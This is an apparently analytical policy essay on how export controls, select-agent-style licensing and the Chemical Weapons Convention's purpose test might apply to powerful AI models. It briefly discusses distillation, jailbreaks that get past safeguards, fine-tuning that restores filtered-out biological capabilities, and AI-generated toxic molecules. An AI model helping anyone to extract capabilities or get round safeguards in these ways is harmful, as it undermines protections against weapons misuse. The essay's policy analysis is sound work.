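No court has ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, and that the company called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*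 (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the controls.

The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout, which creates a legal difficulty. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that "what crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology". If the model did not leave the country, Commerce needs to show that letting someone use it counts as releasing it. The EAR's definition of release requires that something "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person.

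Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat using an AI model as an export. A user types a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology.

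BIS had also told cloud companies for years that they were not exporting. Advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June 2026, support the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning: the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". An agency can change its position, but courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and Lutnick's letter gave none.

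Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which passes on some of the original's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough access lets a competitor build something similar, access arguably reveals the technology.

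Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy with object code, that the possibility of distilling a model should not make a conversation with it a release. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is strong for users inside the country, because someone chatting with a model receives even less than someone who holds the program. It is less direct for users abroad, because sending them object code is an ordinary export, though Anthropic sent them neither source code nor object code.

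Distillation also takes a very large number of queries. The risk of it might justify limiting bulk use, or treating a large-scale extraction campaign as a release when it happens, but it hardly seems to justify requiring a licence for a student who asks Fable 5 to check her essay.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026. The bill would extend BIS's authority to foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators think BIS currently lacks this power, and WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pushed for it. These points suggest that BIS lacks the power, but legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has, and courts are wary of reading much into bills that have not passed.

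The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions during a declared emergency, is not an easy substitute either. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia under the act already cover some cloud-based services. But Congress barred using the act to restrict "informational materials", and a model and its answers arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review.

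The EAR's rule on support by US persons, § 744.6, looks like a better fit because it applies even without an export and covers help to foreign military intelligence as well as weapons work. But it would have limited Commerce to the listed countries, so it could not have supported a worldwide ban.

The better reading of the current text is that ordinary use of a model is not a release. That reading did not help Anthropic's customers in June, because Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties for disobeying the government's letter and complied the same evening. The government withdrew the letter before a judge could consider it, so the law is no clearer than before, and Commerce could do the same again.

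### Whether an answer is controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves meet the EAR's definition of technology, for example if they help someone build controlled software for cyberattacks. The developer has clearly released such an answer to the user, whether or not access also reveals the model itself.

Some of a model's answers would probably count as controlled technology. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", but excludes vulnerability disclosure and incident response. An answer that helped a user in Moscow write such software could need a licence, while a list of flaws for a company to repair probably would not. The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic over the Amazon report would then be about whether particular pieces of text fit an entry on the list, which a lawyer could check.

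Harvard Law Review replies that, in the June letter, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or naming any controlled item that the models would help to build. Mayer Brown similarly argues that the "required" test cannot be applied until someone says what the technology is required for. Harvard Law Review adds that a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written, and that potential access is not a release.

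These objections defeat the outputs theory as a defence of the letter, but a narrower rule could meet them. The harder problem is applying the rule, because a model writes each answer on demand. A company can classify a blueprint before exporting it, but an AI developer would have to classify millions of texts a day, within seconds, and know each reader's nationality.

Rozenshtein recognises that a blanket ban would need a preventive justification. If a developer's filters reliably catch the controlled answers, there is little reason to block everything else, but if they don't, the government can argue that cutting off foreign access is the only sure way to keep those answers from foreign users. Under the outputs theory, whether a ban is lawful would therefore depend on how well the model's safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

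Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly option, in which Commerce's BIS could place models above stated technical limits in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that the control list does not yet cover. Other developers could then tell whether their models were controlled.

### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on a different kind of remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power in another country. US rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it was less clear whether a data centre in, say, Malaysia could buy the chips and let those companies use them over the internet. The agency states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to prevent such arrangements from getting around the existing restrictions.

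The rule took effect on 19 November and added § 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which companies commonly use to train models, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

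BIS expects suppliers to identify the data centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. Splitting the work among several sites that operate as a single pool does not avoid the limit. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

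This approach largely avoids the argument about releases, because shipping a physical chip to Malaysia is clearly an export. BIS attaches the condition about remote users to that shipment, much as it can require a licence for an ordinary item, such as a garden hose, bound for a chemical weapons plant. If the data centre later takes on Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, which needs its own licence. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule, because parts of it seem to regulate the service of providing computing power, including by foreign companies. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

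The rule affects models only indirectly. BIS counts computing power that a permitted customer uses to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one, so a developer renting chips abroad may have to account for its own Chinese customers. But the licence requirement applies to the chips, whatever the models on them can do, so 750 chips running weather forecasts for a company in Shanghai count as much as 750 running cyberattack tools. The main exemption is for systems used only to recommend products or content, and it excludes anything that generates new content. The rule appears not to cover a model that runs on chips in the United States, since no one has exported those chips. Fable 5 could therefore answer questions from Shanghai on servers in Virginia without falling under § 744.24.

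The same rule deleted 4E091, so the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Commerce can still write to a developer, as it did in June, and the end-use rules still apply.

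## Licensed possession under the US select agent program

Under export law, a company usually needs no licence to keep a dangerous item in the United States and show it only to Americans. The US select agent program uses licensed possession, which means that people need permission to hold the item at all. Knowingly possessing a listed pathogen or toxin without the required registration is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison, even for a scientist who only wants to study it. A prosecutor need not show what the holder planned to do with it.

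### How possession became an offence

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist links, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a collection that supplies microbes to laboratories. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, traces the first select agent rules to his case.

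Congress passed the law behind those rules in 1996. It required the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and set procedures for transferring them, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The first list had 42 agents and toxins. Officials picked them from a list already used by the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). But the rules covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without reporting it.

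In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, it was the first law to address possession of select agents. It also barred "restricted persons" from access to them. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required everyone who held a select agent to notify the government, and today's registration system is based on that act.

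Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes how the first prosecutions alarmed American biologists. In one, a Connecticut graduate student had kept old tissue samples from an anthrax-infected cow when he should have destroyed them. Prosecutors charged him under a PATRIOT Act provision against holding a biological agent without a justified peaceful purpose. Someone's purpose is much easier to dispute than their registration, which an official can look up.

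### One laboratory's route through the program

Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, and an agency of the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals or plants. Anthrax threatens both people and animals, so a university that wants to test new antibiotics against it can register with either agency.

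The university's application describes the building, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The university must also appoint a responsible official, who answers for compliance. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, and the university may not hold any of the agents until it has one. Approval can take years. One application approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

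The certificate covers only the agents, rooms and research aims it describes. If the professor's research aims change, the university may need an amendment. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments in 2024, and more than half modified a research aim.

Anyone who will have access to select agents must pass an FBI security risk assessment. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the responsible official requests access for the person, who fills in a form and provides two fingerprint cards. The FBI then checks its records for any of a fixed list of disqualifications, such as serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug use and, for people without permanent residency, certain nationalities. Approval lasts three years.

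At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to access select agents. During the year, the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, and the program refused them access. Seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had been found mentally unfit by a court or similar body. Four people appealed unsuccessfully. The assessment is good at finding people with a disqualifying record, but officials learn little from it about what an applicant with a clean record intends.

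The university also needs a security plan against theft and unauthorised access, a biosafety plan to protect staff from infection, and a plan for responding to incidents. The anthrax bacterium is in Tier 1, the group of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, so the university has further duties, which *Trimming tiers* lists. The laboratory must have at least three security barriers and monitor one of them for attempts to get around it. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they do. The university must also keep assessing whether its staff are suitable, and staff must report relevant changes in themselves and their colleagues. About half of the program's registered institutions hold Tier 1 agents.

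The sender cannot ship the university its first anthrax until the program approves the transfer. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024.

The university must renew its registration about every three years, with a full inspection each time. Inspectors also visit at least once between renewals, often unannounced. If they find serious problems, the university can agree to a correction plan, or it has 30 days to fix them before it risks having its registration suspended or revoked. The program can also refer a case for fines or notify the FBI.

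The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. For 2025, it reported issuing 164 final inspection reports, 20 of them after its target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). Nearly all the delays were due to a 43-day lapse in government funding, when the program could perform only limited functions.

### Experiments that need consent

Even a registered laboratory needs advance approval for some work, known as restricted experiments. Suppose the professor wants to study how anthrax would behave if it resisted an antibiotic that doctors use to treat it, and plans to add a resistance gene that the bacterium does not acquire naturally. This needs approval because the modified bacterium could be harder to treat than the original. Laboratories also need approval to make DNA that encodes extremely lethal toxins, or to combine the virus that causes COVID-19 with genes that make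 the original SARS virus more dangerous.

*Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (Smith, Gangadharan et al., 2023) describes how the CDC decides whether to approve a restricted experiment. The CDC asks the laboratory about the inserted gene, the host organism, the containment and the drugs that would still work. For a new kind of request, a committee of government experts makes a recommendation, and the director of the CDC's select agent division decides. Approval comes with conditions, such as destroying the strains at the end of the study, and does not cover similar work by other institutions or investigators.

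The CDC might therefore allow the professor to test the new antibiotics on ordinary anthrax but refuse permission for the resistant strain. It refused some experiments because the knowledge gained would not have justified the risk, even under the strictest security.

### Losses and releases

Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must report it immediately. A release includes any event that exposes a worker or lets an agent out of its primary containment, such as a needlestick or an animal bite. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. One laboratory found its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping. None of the releases made anyone ill.

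Of the 273 releases, 190 happened at unregistered laboratories. A hospital technician can handle a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knows it contains a select agent. It is not a crime for the hospital to receive the sample. After identifying the agent, the hospital must notify the program and then either register, send the sample to a registered laboratory, or destroy it.

### What the program has prevented

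According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations between 2003 and 2016, when it covered about 300 institutions. They infer that risky practices would have been more common without it. That is plausible, but the figure shows only that inspectors found serious violations and acted on them, not how many accidents or attacks would otherwise have followed. The study also relies on interviews with three former CDC officials, who knew the program well but had all worked for it. All three considered registration effective.

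Refused experiments are better evidence, because each refusal stopped something specific that a laboratory wanted to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that the program had prevented about 10 by late 2021. Smith and colleagues count eight, out of 20 requests between 2014 and 2021 that met the definition of a restricted experiment. All eight would have given a select agent a form of drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. Both figures leave out the years 2006 to 2013, when the CDC refused 60 of 91 restricted experiments. The drop in refusals suggests that researchers learned which proposals would fail and stopped making them.

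The program also reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public. This is a good safety record, but it is much weaker evidence that the program prevents terrorism, because attacks with these pathogens were already extremely rare before the program existed.

### What it costs

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. It estimates that the cost of select agent research, measured by papers per million dollars of funding, rose two- to fivefold. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, one of the researchers says that anthrax research averaged 17 papers per million dollars before 2002 and 3 afterwards.

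The laws may not explain the whole difference. Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply after the letters, and new laboratories and inexperienced teams produce few papers at first. Still, surveys of researchers also suggest that the rules hindered research. About 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations, according to figures from Morse quoted by Anderson-Samways and Acharya.

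Scientists disagreed about whether the rules were too burdensome. In *Bioterrorism*, an editorial in a microbiology journal, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) called the oversight system "functional and robust" and said only money and ideas limited discovery. The editorial cites the study by Dias and colleagues, so the disagreement is partly about whether a higher cost per paper counts as obstruction.

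### An insider and a failed test

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent the 2001 letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a respected scientist with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and licensing would not have kept him out. Ivins continued to work with anthrax for years under the new rules. The government added the Tier 1 suitability checks in 2012 to address this problem, but they depend on colleagues noticing and reporting changes in a person's behavior.

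In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had sent live anthrax to dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad over about a decade. Its staff had irradiated the spores and believed them dead, but their tests had missed survivors. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so nobody had sought approval for the transfers, and many of the recipients were not equipped to handle live spores. No one fell ill. The program had in effect let the sender decide whether the material was still dangerous. Since 2017 it has required laboratories to validate their methods of killing select agents.

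The government had already been reconsidering the rules. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that several high-profile incidents in 2014 led the White House to order reviews. In one incident that year, staff clearing a storeroom on a government research campus near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s that were not on any inventory.

### Registering the holders of model weights

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the program is a good precedent for licensing AI, largely because it covers research. Most licensing regimes apply only once a company wants to sell or deploy a product. Research on anthrax is itself dangerous, and developing an AI model can be too, because someone could steal the model's weights before its release. They would require licences only for the highest-risk models, so that most AI research would not need one.

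The closest equivalent to a select agent would be the weights of a model above some capability threshold. A company would have to register before holding them, name a responsible official, and list the data centres that store or run the model. Cloud providers with copies might need to register too. Few organisations can train the most capable models, so the register would probably start with far fewer entries than the select agent program's 230.

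A possession offence would be particularly useful after a theft. If stolen weights appeared online, prosecutors could charge anyone who knowingly kept a copy, without proving that the person had taken part in the theft or planned to misuse the model. But the offence would also apply to a curious student, as the PATRIOT Act did to the one in Connecticut. It would also be hard to combine with open-weight release, because everyone who downloaded a model above the threshold would need to register.

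A developer may also discover a dangerous capability only when it tests the finished model. Under a rule like the one for hospitals, the discovery would not be an offence, but the developer would have to notify the regulator promptly and then either register, transfer the weights to a registered holder or delete them.

Staff vetting carries over well to AI because a developer can usually list the employees who are able to copy the weights, and it could submit their names for a government records check. Unlike the deemed-export rule, the check would also cover American employees. It would do little to stop the kind of insider the FBI believed Ivins was, so a developer would also need something like the Tier 1 duties.

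Approved transfers also have a clear equivalent in AI, since developers sometimes send model weights to a cloud provider or an outside tester. The difficult case is a model that its developer considers harmless and wants to release openly. Some developers of biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences, remove data on dangerous pathogens before training. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that this safeguard is not robust, because coding agents can help users fine-tune a model to recover some of what the filtering removed. Releasing such a model could repeat Dugway's mistake. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to show that the dangerous capability stays absent after serious attempts to restore it.

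The analogy is weakest for prior consent to training runs. When the professor proposes to insert a resistance gene, reviewers know the gene, the bacterium and the drug. An AI developer can tell reviewers how much computing power and data it will use, but often cannot predict what the model will be able to do. Anderson-Samways and Acharya raise this problem and suggest that regulators may need to slow or pause development where predictions are too uncertain. That would be a far heavier restriction than the CDC's review, which refused an average of one experiment a year between 2014 and 2021.

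Requiring prior approval makes more sense when the purpose of the training is to produce the dangerous ability. For example, fine-tuning a biological model on human viruses resembles a restricted experiment, because the developer can describe the property it wants to add before training begins.

### Trusted access

AI developers already do their own vetting of users through trusted-access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that model safeguards withhold from everyone else. OpenAI runs one for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. Righetti and colleagues recommend such programmes for powerful biological models, with "know-your-customer" checks like those banks make, and suggest that developers of general-purpose models similarly restrict help with modifying biological models. They also point to a proposal for tiered access to pathogen data, under which researchers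 would need accreditation and approval of their intended use to obtain the most worrying new datasets.

Under the select agent program, the government decides who gets access, whereas an AI developer sets its own criteria and earns money from the customers it approves. The developer also cannot search FBI records for an applicant's convictions. An applicant it rejects can legally go to a competitor with looser rules, but a scientist whom the government refuses access to anthrax cannot legally get it from another laboratory. The June 2026 arrangement for Mythos 5 was closer to a government licence, because the Commerce Department approved the list of institutions, but it depended on an export order that lasted less than three weeks.

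A large advantage of trusted access is that a developer can monitor approved users continuously, whereas an inspector visits a laboratory every year or two and sees little of what happens between visits. This monitoring could matter more than the identity check for the weapon customer from the opening example, particularly if he has a clean record and a plausible job.

The advantage disappears if the approved user receives the weights, which could happen with a biological model that researchers run on their own computers. The programme then becomes much more like select agent registration, except that nobody inspects the holder afterwards.

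### Using a model without holding it

A person can't use anthrax without physical access to it, so a rule about possession also covers use. The select agent regulations treat a person as having "access" if they possess an agent, with the ability to "carry, use, or manipulate" it, or are able to gain possession. A remote user can use an AI model without being able to carry it away, so requiring a licence to hold the weights, like an export control on them, would not affect a customer who wants the model's help with a weapon.

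A regulator could make the developer vet its users as a condition of registration. Vetting every user would be difficult, because popular AI models have millions of users and the select agent program clears about 9,000 people. The developer could instead vet only those who want the dangerous capabilities and let everyone else use the rest of the model. But then only the model's safeguards would keep unvetted users from those capabilities, and a jailbreak would give them the same help as vetted users.

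An inventory check can reveal a stolen vial but not a copied file of model weights, because the original stays in place. Inventories can fail for pathogens too. An insider could take a tiny sample from a flask and grow more at home without changing the number of flasks, and the smallpox vials show that inventories can also omit material a lab holds. But growing a pathogen takes skill and time, while a copied model is ready to run. Records of who had read or moved the files, and limits on how fast data can leave the building, would therefore help a regulator of model weights more than stocktaking.

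The select agent program also relies on knowledge that the government already has. Federal laboratories work with the same pathogens, and about 30% of the people cleared for access work in those laboratories. The program employs its own inspectors. Several of their former colleagues told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that the inspectors were technically capable but needed more training to keep up with research. In AI, most experts work for the companies that a regulator would inspect, which pay far more than a government does. Anderson-Samways and Acharya still think a well-funded agency could inspect these companies with regular outside advice. Without such an agency, inspectors would have to rely largely on the developers' own tests to decide which models needed a licence.

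## Purpose as the test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by the holder's purpose. Requiring a licence for possession, as the United States does for anthrax, would be unworkable for most toxic chemicals, because factories, farms and hospitals use them every day. A similar purpose test looks attractive for AI models, since most people use them for harmless things.

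### The general purpose criterion

Under the general purpose criterion in Article II(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, "toxic chemicals and their precursors" are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections and publishes its text.

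A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at some stage in producing a toxic chemical. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets, and police may use tear gas on rioters.

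A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a shell to gas its enemies. The type and quantity of a chemical must also fit the peaceful purpose. A waterworks could not justify holding sarin, a nerve agent with no use in treating drinking water, and it would struggle to justify a hundred years' supply of chlorine.

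A chemical can become a weapon when only the purpose of the people holding it changes. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies, describes how in 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq seized lorries carrying chlorine to Baghdad for water purification and used them in attacks.

The purpose criterion also covers chemicals not yet invented. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) proposes a similar definition for weapons in space, where almost any object could damage another and critics say a weapon cannot be defined.

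### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can't see intentions, so the Convention lists certain chemicals in three schedules and requires member states to declare the sites that handle them. The schedules determine what states must report and where inspectors go, but the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no permitted use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total and must declare any site that produces more than 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. A site must declare when it produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and the OPCW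 can inspect the site once annual production reaches 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance.

States must also declare plants that make large amounts of certain unlisted organic chemicals. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that many of these plants are small and flexible, which makes them easier to convert to weapons production.

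At a declared plant, inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate and complete, and whether the plant is making any undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. These checks make it harder to lie about the plant's purpose, because the records, equipment and samples all have to match the stated purpose, but they do not prove what the owner intends. The OPCW carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and June 2014, according to its fact sheet on the American Chemical Society's website.

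The system depends on honest and complete declarations. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, said in 2025 that almost a third of member states had no national legislation to enforce their obligations. The OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), which reports her remarks, says this has led to significant underreporting. Inspectors also find that exporters and importers report different figures for the same trade.

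Chlorine is not on any schedule, and the rule for other plants does not cover it because it is not an organic chemical. As a result, the treaty's routine inspections do not track one of the chemicals most often used as a weapon in this century. Governments can fill the gap with their own measures. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls for unlisted chemicals that someone might divert.

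### Inspections on demand

The Convention has a stronger procedure for suspected cheating, called a challenge inspection. *Article IX*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lets any member state ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

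No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2021, according to Bertha, although some had strong suspicions. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting an inspection. Asked about this in the early 2000s, John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, called the OPCW "a very troubled organization", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*.

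States have other reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may come from a secret source. The inspectors might also find nothing, either because the suspicion was wrong or because someone had moved the evidence, and the accused state would then claim to have been cleared. Bertha adds that because the procedure has gone unused for so long, governments and the press would expect a great deal of the first inspection, so an inconclusive result could discredit the whole procedure.

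In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, Syria. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, including a research centre at Barzah where the two most recent OPCW inspections had found no scheduled chemicals. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

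Greengarden also explains why the earlier visits to Barzah were largely inconclusive. The OPCW had specially ordered these visits, but the first took place more than five weeks after Syria received notice, and inspectors did not see every area. The OPCW's reports did not list the chemicals the samples were tested for. If Syria had kept chlorine there, a test for scheduled chemicals would have missed it, and Syria could have said the chlorine was for making medicines.

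The OPCW and the United Nations created several new bodies to investigate Syria. One of them, the Fact-Finding Mission, could start work without a formal accusation from any state. Arise News' *Ukraine Calls for Probe into Suspected Russian Use of Chemical Weapons* reports that Ukraine similarly asked the OPCW in 2025 for a new "independent and impartial mechanism" to investigate suspected Russian use of chemical weapons.

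### How lists fall behind

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Novichoks were not on any of the Convention's schedules. Member states agreed in 2019 to add them, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack.

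The Novichok poison was already a chemical weapon in 2018, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for harm. But states did not have to declare Novichoks, so routine inspections did not cover them.

The amendment did not close the gap either. In October 2020 the OPCW reported that samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny contained a nerve agent that was structurally similar to the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the schedules.

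AI could widen the gap. In a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues, a generative model proposed some 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in about six hours. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) expects some of them to be absent from the schedules and at least as toxic as VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents known. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so their toxicity is a prediction. Jogalekar proposes that the OPCW assess chemicals by their biological effects as well as their structure. This would help inspectors more than it would change the law, since the criterion already covers any of these molecules made as a weapon.

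Designing a molecule is also much easier than making it. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of 25 independent experts, warned in 2023 that people could misuse AI to find new ways of making chemical weapons and to produce them faster. The board also thought that AI could improve inspections and research on medical treatments, according to *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025).

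The board then set up a temporary working group on AI, which held its first formal meeting in April 2025. Some of its members concluded that software for planning how to make a chemical was already reliable, but that automated laboratories could not yet dependably make chemicals remotely. A speaker from a company that sells such software estimated that 30% to 50% of chemical reactions fail. A Cambridge chemist told the group that truly predictive models of chemistry were decades away.

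Others were more worried. At an OPCW conference on AI in October 2024, the main message on chemistry was that freely available planning tools could let people with little training make chemicals that previously required an expert (Heydenrych, *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*). The working group's distinction between planning and making is more convincing, because a reaction can still fail when the plan is good. But AI models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so the group's judgement about laboratories may already be out of date.

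Browne told the working group that new production methods might also let people make chemical weapons in amounts too small to declare. The OPCW is considering basing inspections more on risk and less on the schedules, but its members disagree on how to define risk.

### The record

The Convention, which all but four countries have joined, has had its greatest success in disarmament. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last of the chemical weapons that member states had declared. Clapham and Hotchkiss, who work for the OPCW, put the total at over 72,000 tonnes over 26 years. Inspectors had a clear task because governments had told them where the weapons were, and inspectors could watch the weapons being destroyed.

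The Convention has done less to stop a member that lies. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and amended its first declaration four times by the end of 2014. Researchers whom Greengarden cites counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98% to the government. Many of the attacks came after Syria joined.

In 2017 a joint OPCW and UN team held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, so in 2018 a majority of OPCW members gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers in Syria. In 2020 its new team blamed Syrian forces for other attacks. This was the first time that OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Members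 suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

The OPCW has also confirmed nerve agents in the Skripal and Navalny cases, but it did not say who was responsible. Britain and others blamed Russia, which denies it. In Ukraine, the OPCW found tear gas in samples from the front lines, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Police may use tear gas, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare, so where the samples came from matters as much as the chemical.

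The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also applies a purpose test, banning agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no organisation to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments learned its scale mostly from defectors. Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention despite inspections, but the inspectors gave other governments physical evidence of what it had done.

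### A model without a single purpose

If a law treated an AI model as a weapon unless its holder intended it for permitted purposes, nearly every developer would pass the test. A company that sells a model for programming and office work has a peaceful purpose, just as a chlorine manufacturer does. The customer in the opening example who wanted a weapon has a different purpose, but it concerns only his own use of the model, so the test would have to apply to each request.

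A few specialised models are easier to judge by purpose than general-purpose ones. If a developer trains a model specifically to design more toxic molecules, the training data and the way outputs are scored can reveal that purpose before anyone uses the model. A general-purpose model learns chemistry along with law, cookery and many other subjects, so its training is weaker evidence of a harmful purpose.

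The phrase "types and quantities" is also hard to apply to a request. "Type" partly applies, because a few requests, like Schedule 1 chemicals, have little or no peaceful use. A developer could refuse to explain how to produce a nerve agent without asking why the user wants to know.

"Quantity" has no clear counterpart in AI. An inspector can calculate whether a waterworks' stock of chlorine is reasonable from how much water it treats. The length of an AI model's answer is a poor guide to its danger, because a single sentence could solve the one problem preventing someone from building a weapon, and a whole textbook might not help them at all.

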